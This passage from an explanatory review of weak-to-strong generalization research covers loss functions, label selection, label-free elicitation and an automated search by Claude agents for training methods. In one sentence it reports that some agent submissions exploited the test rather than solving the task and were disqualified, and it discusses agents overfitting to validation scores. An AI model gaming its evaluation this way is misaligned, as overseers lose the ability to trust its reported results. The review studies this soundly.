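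Some of the differences in PGR reflect small differences in accuracy. On SciQ with the Qwen supervisor, the supervisor and ceiling were only 9.6 points apart, so an accuracy gain of 1.4 points raised PGR from 45% to 59%. The drop on BoolQ with GPT-2 was 3.7 points of accuracy, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

### Results on preference data

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested reverse KL on a harmlessness dataset and a helpfulness dataset, both made up of human and AI preferences between pairs of responses. With GPT-2 models, it beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset. With Pythia, another family of small models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggested that the more capable Pythia supervisors made fewer of the errors that reverse KL guards against. If so, the advantage may shrink further with better supervisors.

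They also tried the confidence loss on the harmlessness data with GPT-2 models and found a slight gain over ordinary cross-entropy. They set α to only 0.2 because their batches of 16 examples made the student's part of the loss unstable. At that value, the student's predictions can override only labels close to 0.5, so a large effect was unlikely. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy in the confidence loss improved accuracy again.

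Later work with larger models did not confirm the gain on harmlessness. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. On harmlessness, the confidence loss was less accurate than cross-entropy for five of six model pairs, though never by more than 0.4 points. On helpfulness, it was more accurate for all six, by less than 0.4 points for four pairs and by 1.3 and 1.7 points for the two with a 14-billion-parameter student. These figures are the best of several settings for α and its schedule, so the comparison favors the confidence loss.

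The schedule may also have put the confidence loss at a disadvantage. In the paper's formula, the weight that rises from zero is on the weak label, whereas the 2023 study put it on the student's own answer. The student would therefore start by training on its own guesses. This could be a notation error, but if the code did the same, the paper tested a different method from the one in the 2023 study. Xu and colleagues themselves warned that this early phase needs careful tuning.

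Combining losses gave better results. One combination used reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of examples on which the supervisor was least confident, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Another added the two losses. For a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the sum raised accuracy on helpfulness from 67.9% to 70.9%. Reverse cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, by 17 points for one student and 12 for the other. Reverse KL differs from reverse cross-entropy by an entropy term, so it might not fail in the same way. Still, the argument for reverse losses should be strongest on problems with many classes, and this result doesn't support it.

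Results for the Jensen–Shannon loss were less encouraging on preference data than on SciQ and BoolQ. Yao, Xu and colleagues found it marginally worse than cross-entropy on unaltered weak labels. When they reversed half of the labels at random, Jensen–Shannon beat cross-entropy in 10 of 12 cases, but every model scored below 50% accuracy on harmlessness, so the better loss was still useless there. When they reversed fewer labels, a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance, held up best. Its advantage shrank once they added the confidence term, which already reduces the effect of noisy labels.

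Random reversals are also easier to handle than a weak supervisor's errors. A weak supervisor tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and a student can learn that pattern, unlike random noise. A loss that withstands random noise may therefore do little against a real supervisor's errors.

### Choosing labels instead of changing the loss

The confidence loss counts the student's answer on every example, whether or not the student knows the subject. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tries to tell these cases apart. It tests the student on ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers, and uses the results to train it to predict, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly. During weak-to-strong training, the student uses its own answer as the label when its predicted probability of being correct is above 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted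 slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

The method had the highest PGR in all six comparisons. On BoolQ with GPT-2, it reached 15%, compared with minus 11% for the confidence loss. But it also used ARC questions with correct answers, which the other methods did not have. To measure the effect of this extra supervision, the researchers trained the student on the ARC task alongside the weak labels, without using its predictions to choose labels. With the Qwen supervisor, this alone produced about three quarters of the method's improvement over naive finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Selecting labels improved the results further in each case, but much of the method's lead may come from the extra supervision.

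The strong model's ability to judge its own knowledge also has limits. After training on ARC alone, its predictions had a ROC AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.48, no better than guessing. The method worked on material fairly close to ARC but failed on harder problems of a different kind, which are more like the questions on which people could not check a superhuman model's answers.

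*Trust Functions* (2026) evaluates the supervisor rather than the student, using the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each weak label is correct. The student is trained only on labels predicted to be correct. Students trained this way often matched the strong ceiling and sometimes exceeded it. They could also supervise further students, with accuracy improving at each step. Earlier attempts to filter labels, such as by the supervisor's stated confidence, had mostly failed. This suggests that the supervisor's activations contain information about its errors that its stated probabilities do not. Changes to the loss also seem less important, since a student trained on mostly correct labels has little need to depart from them.

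### When the confidence loss helps

Much of the variation makes sense if the loss's benefit depends on whether the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. The student's accuracy lead is therefore the share of questions that only the student gets right, minus the share that only the supervisor gets right. Strengthening the student's answers does more good than harm when its lead is large, because it is then right in most disagreements, but a student with almost no lead is wrong in nearly half of them.

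The figures in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allow a rough check. In this table, the lead is the naively trained student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, and the last column is the further change in accuracy from adding the confidence loss.

| Dataset and supervisor | Student's lead (points) | Change from confidence loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 13.2 | +4.3 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 4.8 | +1.4 |
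| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 4.3 | +1.4 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 1.9 | +1.7 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 1.0 | −3.7 |

The case with the largest lead also has the largest gain, and the case with the smallest lead has the only decline, although BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor does not fit the pattern well. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and accuracy at the end of naive finetuning only approximates the student's accuracy during training with the confidence loss. But the same explanation fits the original exceptions. Small students know little more than their supervisors, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels, there is no reason to give a large student's own answers extra weight.

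It also shows why a large gap in size is not enough. GPT-2 is much further in size from Qwen-14B than Qwen-1.8B is, and the confidence loss helped the student more on SciQ when GPT-2 was the supervisor. On BoolQ the larger gap made the results worse, because GPT-2's labels had brought out almost none of what the student could do. Qwen-14B scored 89.9% on BoolQ after training on correct labels, so it was capable of doing far better than its supervisor. The loss can only strengthen answers the student already gives, so knowledge that has not yet affected those answers does not help.

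If people cannot answer the questions, they cannot measure the student's lead directly, so it would be hard to know in advance whether the confidence loss would correct errors or entrench them. EleutherAI drew a similar lesson from its uneven results, arguing that anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization would need some questions with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision, to check that the model had generalized as intended.

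## Comparisons with prompting and with training that uses no weak labels

A student can outperform its weak supervisor without learning much from it. A small supervisor can be easy to outperform, and the strong model may already have been able to do the task. In that case, a short prompt or training on labels it generated itself could have worked just as well. PGR does not account for this possibility because it leaves out what the strong model can do without weak labels.

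### What a fair comparison needs

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used a measure that avoids this problem. Their supervision gap recovered (SGR) replaces the weak supervisor's score with that of the untrained strong model:

SGR = (trained model − untrained strong model) / (strong ceiling − untrained strong model)

Hase and colleagues designed SGR for a different kind of training, but the same formula works for weak labels. Suppose again that the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the strong model scores 72% with only a prompt, the weak labels added only 3 of the 18 points available, and SGR is 0.17. Hase and colleagues used the untrained strong model as the baseline because in their experiments such models did much better than trained weak ones.

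The stricter baseline can make the result look better. In *Great Models Think Alike*, the strong models initially performed worse than their supervisors, so the same results give a PGR of about 0.46 but an SGR of about 0.66.

A fair comparison also needs a carefully written prompt, and the same pretrained model and unlabelled questions for every method. If one method uses correct labels to choose its settings or decide when to stop training, the others should have them too.

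### Prompting in the 2023 study

Burns and colleagues compared prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, with finetuning on seven of their 22 language tasks. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while their few-shot prompts also included five examples with answers. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the largest models. In those models, few-shot prompting with correct answers rivalled finetuning on correct labels for many of the tasks, so getting them to use what they knew was fairly easy.

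The researchers then used the weak supervisor's answers in the prompt's five examples, which gave lower accuracy than correct answers did. Small students did badly with this method, but the largest did about as well as with naive finetuning on weak labels, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did somewhat better than both. The comparison did not include chess or reward modeling.

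Burns and colleagues warned against relying on the prompting results. They conjectured, but did not test, that examples of the tasks in the pretraining data help prompting more than they help finetuning. A superhuman model may have knowledge that no person ever wrote down, and a prompt might not bring out that knowledge as easily.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did away with the supervisor and trained models on labels that the models had generated themselves. Two of the authors, Collin Burns and Jan Leike, had worked on the 2023 study. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score on this formula:

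score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It then sums these values. Suppose the examples are claims about which of two actions is more harmless. If the labels favor honesty over lying and correct code over cheating on the tests, each label is easy to predict from the other because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness. The labels would be harder to predict if they favored honesty over lying but cheating over correct code.

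Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The rules are that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A, and that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct. The weight α sets the balance between predictability and consistency.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

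1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest. It can also return to an earlier example and change its label.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
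4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search recover from bad early labels.

The researchers then finetune the pretrained model on the finished labels, or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

The ICM experiments used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The training sets for the first three tasks below had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for labels from different sources.

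| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (crowdsourced) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

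On the three tasks that had correct labels, ICM came within about a point of training on them. On Alpaca, it beat training on crowdsourced human labels by 2.5 points. Each of those training labels came from one person, whereas the test used the majority view of four, so the result shows only that ICM beats cheap, noisy human labels, not careful ones. The blog task is the closest to supervising a superhuman model, because the five people the researchers recruited were only 60% accurate on it.

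To test whether any mostly correct labels would work as well on these tasks, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and reversed some at random until they were as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on these labels did substantially worse. ICM's errors seem to do less harm than random ones because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

### A reward model without human labels

Reward modeling gave the worst results in the 2023 study. Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used that model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in its products.

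The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they may not match people's preferences.

A direct test of the reward models was less favorable to ICM. With 5,000 pairs each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Good human labels therefore seem to contain information that a strong model does not supply, but it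 takes thousands of them to make a difference.

### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. They started with few-shot prompts with random labels. These labels contained no information about the right answers, but the prompts recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with correct ones. Much of the apparent gain from labels on these tasks comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

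Most of the rest came from bootstrapping, which here means using the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. With contradictions removed after each round, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that nearly matching a few thousand correct labels on such datasets is "not a very high bar". Other tasks are harder. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, human-tuned baselines reached a PGR of only 0.23.

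The match with correct labels also depended on the training sets being small. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples, training with correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Large sets of correct labels probably teach a model new things, which the model's own labels cannot do. The researchers did not run ICM at this size.

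They also found problems with the original ICM experiments. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. If the model was confident about one answer to a question, the rule could lead it to the right labels for the others. This probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule. The prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the untrained models look worse than they were. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, not 65%, which left only about three points between the untrained model and prompting with many correct labels.

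ICM proved hard to reproduce. With the published code and the same settings, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. A user without correct labels to check against would not know to stop at the peak.

### Stress tests of label-free methods

Methods like ICM find whichever concept best organizes the examples for the model, and this may not be the one that people want. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since the model had no way to infer this preference from the task. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such failures theoretically. In their account, the training signal in ICM and similar methods comes from what the model learned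 in pretraining, so these methods should work only when the pretrained model's predictions are close to the right answers.

The poem task was designed to be impossible. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests closer to real use. They used bootstrapped prompts instead of ICM, which takes more compute. They also tested linear probes that search for a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. All the experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

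**Salient features other than truth.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Adding to the prompt that a professor favored one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test used statements by politicians and others, taken from a fact-checking website. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

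A system that looks for malicious code will see mostly harmless examples, so its training set will be imbalanced. The researchers trained on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether each method could rank safe sequences above malicious ones. No method that learned from these examples had a ROC AUC above 0.75. Imbalance was not the only cause, because results were already poor with balanced data. The researchers' shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes those poor results partly to features such as answer length. On mathematics problems, training only on correct solutions worsened the probes' results, but training only on incorrect ones, surprisingly, did not.

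**Impossible tasks.** The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and neutral about the opinions. Some methods had a ROC AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all were roughly as confident in the opinions as in the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

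Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was combining the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, in the hope that some had found the right concept. This worked for one kind of probe on the political statements, where its answers matched factual accuracy better than political leaning, but the same probes failed on a similar test with toxic comments. The second was adding correct labels from a much easier task, either to help train a probe or to decide how much weight each probe should get. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable on any of the three challenges.

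These failures are hard to notice in practice, because people would use label-free methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Training on easy examples

A probe trained with correct labels on a very simple task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, did much better on the malicious commands. Its ROC AUC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The method is an extreme case of easy-to-hard training, which uses correct labels but only for questions that people can answer reliably.

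Hase and colleagues tested easy-to-hard training with Llama 2 70B on science exams, general knowledge and school mathematics. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, then compared training on easy and hard questions. On the hard test questions, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and the model trained on hard examples. Ten easy examples in a prompt were often enough. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

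They also simulated labelling errors, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On the high-school and college science questions, easy examples gave better results than hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Many weak supervisors make more errors than that, so a few correct labels on easy questions could well be more useful than weak labels on hard ones.

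Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. They trained a reward model on the three easiest of five levels of competition mathematics and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. That model solved 34.0% of 500 test problems. The previous best model, trained on all five levels, solved 33.0%. But most of the new model's gain over ordinary finetuning was on the easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the two hardest levels it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of about three problems. Using the reward model to choose among many solutions helped more. On interview-level programming problems, picking the best of 16 programs raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.0% to 10.7%.

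More recent results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them, and split each benchmark into ten levels. They finetuned Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time. Gains were mostly limited to neighboring levels, and when the training and test levels were far enough apart, the models sometimes did worse than before finetuning.

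These results do not directly contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people, and people can label the questions they find easy. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, which leaves less for finetuning to bring out. Still, the study shows that success on somewhat harder questions does not guarantee success on much harder ones. The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training Qwen models on small graph problems improved their results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised finetuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

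### What weak labels could still add

On familiar language tasks, the comparisons make the original gains less impressive. If random labels can recover half or more of the gap between an untrained model and one prompted with correct labels, much of a student's accuracy may come from seeing the format of the task, and little from the correctness of its supervisor's labels. This explanation fits the largest models in the 2023 study better than the smaller ones, because prompting brought out little of what the smaller models could do.

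Weak labels might be more useful for showing a model which concept people mean. Suppose a label-free method finds two ways to divide 1,000 statements in half, one by truth and one by an unrelated feature such as political leaning. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to politics, would agree with the first division on about 600 statements and with the second on about 500. That difference is too large to be chance, so even these poor labels would identify the right division. Weak labels would also work for the poem task, which no label-free method can solve.

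Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong methods, so their experiments cannot show whether weak labels would have prevented the failures they found. That probably depends on the supervisor's errors. If the people labelling the mathematics solutions also trusted the professor, their labels would favor the professor's answer, and training on those labels would make the problem worse.

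## An automated search for better training methods

By 2026, researchers had tried by hand only a few of the many ways to combine weak labels with a student model's existing knowledge. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had used nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better methods. These agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and kept whatever raised PGR. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that people had tuned on the same task.

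### The task and the human baselines

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. The three yes-or-no tasks were predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, checking solutions to math problems, and checking computer programs. Each task had a test from the same source as the training data and an out-of-distribution test.

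| Task | Training and same-source test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. One was ordinary training on all the weak labels, and another kept only the labels the supervisor was confident about. Unsupervised elicitation trained the student on labels derived from its own zero-shot answers. Critic training used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference, measured on both kinds of test data. Most baselines scored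 around 0.2 across the three tasks.

The researchers also tested zero-shot prompting, the comparison that PGR leaves out. They used a prompt that Anthropic had already optimized heavily for its own pretrained models.

### How the agents searched

Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared findings and code with the others through a forum and a common code store. The researchers removed all correct labels from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent the trained student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

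The researchers searched only on chat preference. They found that the other two tasks contained patterns that revealed many answers without help from the supervisor or the student's knowledge, so they kept those tasks for testing finished methods.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. A second team of nine agents started without assigned directions and soon converged on a few similar ideas, mostly forms of self-training. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team reached almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.7. The final score therefore depended partly on a little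 human guidance at the start.

Some entries exploited the test instead of solving the task, and the researchers disqualified those they detected.

The comparison with the human baseline is uneven because the two researchers tuned four published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more attempts. The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 shows what a long, open-ended search can add to existing methods, but not how well people would have done with the same freedom and budget.

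### A consistency probe refined by an evolution strategy

Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, and the highest-scoring one reached 0.93. It relies on the requirement that a model that prefers reply A to reply B should still prefer A when the replies appear in the opposite order.

1. The student reads every comparison in both orders. At each layer of the model, the method trains a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on the activations to give confident and opposite answers for the two orders. It keeps the layer where this works best. No labels are involved so far.
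2. The probe separates the two replies but cannot tell which side of the division means "better". The method picks the reading that agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Each example gets a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one. The method then draws a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often.
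4. The student trains on this set for one pass, in both orders, with the supervisor's soft labels as targets.
5. An evolution strategy then adjusts the student further. It makes a small random change to the weights added by low-rank finetuning, tries the opposite change as well, scores both versions on 200 unlabelled training examples and moves the weights toward the better one. It repeats this many times.
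6. The whole procedure runs with 16 different random seeds. The final prediction is an average over the 16 students that leaves out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 5, called the fitness, is an average over examples of this product:

fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the first reply being better, and q is the same probability after the replies are swapped. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence.

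| Student's behavior | p | q | Consistency | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The evolution strategy therefore trains the student not to favor a reply because of its position. But a student that consistently prefers the worse reply scores as well as one that consistently prefers the better one, so the earlier steps must already have taught the student to tend to prefer the better reply.

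This method gets most of its signal from the direction in the student's activations and from the student's confidence and consistency. The weak labels set the probe's sign, provide a check on each example and serve as targets for one short round of training. So they mainly identify which concept people mean, which label-free methods cannot do. They can fail if the supervisor's errors follow the same misleading feature as the probe.

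### A model of which labels to believe

The posterior label model, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the correct answer as unknown and estimates it from both models' opinions.

1. Before any training, the student answers each comparison several times, with different prompt templates and in both orders. Three templates, for example, give six answers. For each, the method records the margin, which is the log probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B.
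2. The margins give a prior, the probability that A is better before taking the weak label into account.
3. The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. It uses the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between prompts and whether they agree with the weak label. Since there are no correct labels to compare with, it looks for the error rates that would make the observed weak labels most likely.
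4. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the weak label to give a posterior, a new soft label for each example.
5. The student trains on the new labels. The method then estimates the supervisor's error rates again, this time with the trained student's predictions, and recomputes the labels. It goes through this cycle twice. Statisticians call the procedure expectation–maximization, or EM.

Suppose the student's prior gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On difficult examples, the supervisor might choose B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The posterior for A is then (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.61, so the new label still favors A. On easy examples, the two rates might be 90% and 10%, which lowers the posterior for A to about 0.21, so the new label favors B.

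The student's own answer thus serves as the prior for each example, and the weak labels serve as evidence, with more weight where the supervisor seems reliable. If the supervisor seems no better than chance, the posterior equals the prior and the method becomes label-free elicitation. Unlike the confidence loss, the method varies the weight of the student's answer from example to example. However, it depends on the student's untrained answers being reasonably good, and it cannot detect when both models make the same mistake.

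### The simpler methods

The other three methods stay closer to ordinary training.

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the student | How it uses the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution strategy | 0.93 | A direction in its activations; consistency and confidence | To orient the probe, weight examples and start training |
| Posterior label model | 0.78 | Its untrained answers to several prompts | As evidence of varying reliability |
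| Overlap density | 0.75 | Its internal representations of the examples | Keeps the half that best fits those representations |
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing beyond ordinary training | Trains on the most confident half first, then on all |
| Adaptive smoothing | 0.62 | How much its loss on each example falls during training | Replaces them with the student's cross-validated predictions and softens those for examples it learns little from |

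Two of these resemble methods that had failed before. Overlap density chooses which labels to keep partly with a logistic regression and partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. EleutherAI had unsuccessfully filtered labels with the same two tools. However, overlap density drops far more examples and adds two more criteria, and the tasks and students also differed.

The two-phase curriculum is a small change to one of the human baselines, which trained only on confident labels. It starts the same way, then continues on all the labels at half the learning rate. A rise from roughly 0.2 to 0.68 is surprisingly large for such a change. Either the details of training matter more than earlier studies assumed, or some of the rise comes from picking a lucky run. Code complexity rose early in the search and then leveled off while PGR kept rising, so the methods did not get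 their scores by piling up tricks.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers tested whether the agents' two best methods also worked on math and code verification. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code result is half as good as the other two but about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on math and made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on math. The posterior label model would fit that description. When the student's first answers are poor, they provide little useful signal, and a method that relies on them may train the student to be more confident in them.

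The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies it as the posterior label model, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preference. That was not the highest score on that task, so the trial does not show how the best method would do in a production system.

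Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's margins, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer signal, but they did not try this. One trial of one method is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it fits the result on code, where the method also depended on a signal that was strong in the original setting and weak in the new one.

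### Why 0.97 is partly a product of selection

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a method's performance if researchers use it once, after making all their choices. Here the agents received a test score after every submission and used it to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to compare candidates during development. The out-of-distribution questions had the same problem because they were part of the same score.

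Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody tries to game the test. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.80 and random variation shifts each measurement by about 0.04. The highest measurement will be about 0.90 on average. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls this effect the overfitting tax and uses the April study as one of its examples.

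An automated search can nearly eliminate the error it is scored on without improving predictions for new cases. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent developed its methods on six models and received an error score for each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had kept out of the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

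Six models are very little data, however, and larger validation sets are harder to overfit. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including reward modeling. Most of the tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples. When the agents received only their validation scores, those scores stayed close to their results on fresh data over as many as several hundred attempts. The agents overfitted badly only when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In that condition, 38 of 102 recorded models did over 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data.

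The April agents also saw scores but not labels, which is closer to the condition in which little went wrong. Still, small errors in accuracy can cause large errors in PGR. In one version of Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents were told only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best. Validation accuracy and accuracy on fresh data differed by up to 1.9 points on five classification tasks. If the supervisor were 10 points below the ceiling, an error of that size would change PGR by 0.19.

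Selection therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.97, but is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23. The agents' best method recovered nearly as much of the gap on the math data, which they had not searched on, and several different methods also scored far above the baselines. At least for this pair of models, students can recover much more than earlier methods had elicited, which counts against EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training already elicits nearly everything a student knows. It remains doubtful whether the agents found methods that work in general, since the results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that some of the gain depends on the models and data they searched on.

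Better experimental design can limit the problem. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that enter machine-learning competitions, attributes part of the gap between validation and test results to using the same dataset to guide the search and to choose the winner. According to Akhbari, the AIRA_2 system divides its data into one part for training, one for guiding the search and one that stays hidden until the search is over. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend that future work use several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterward.

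### What a later search did differently

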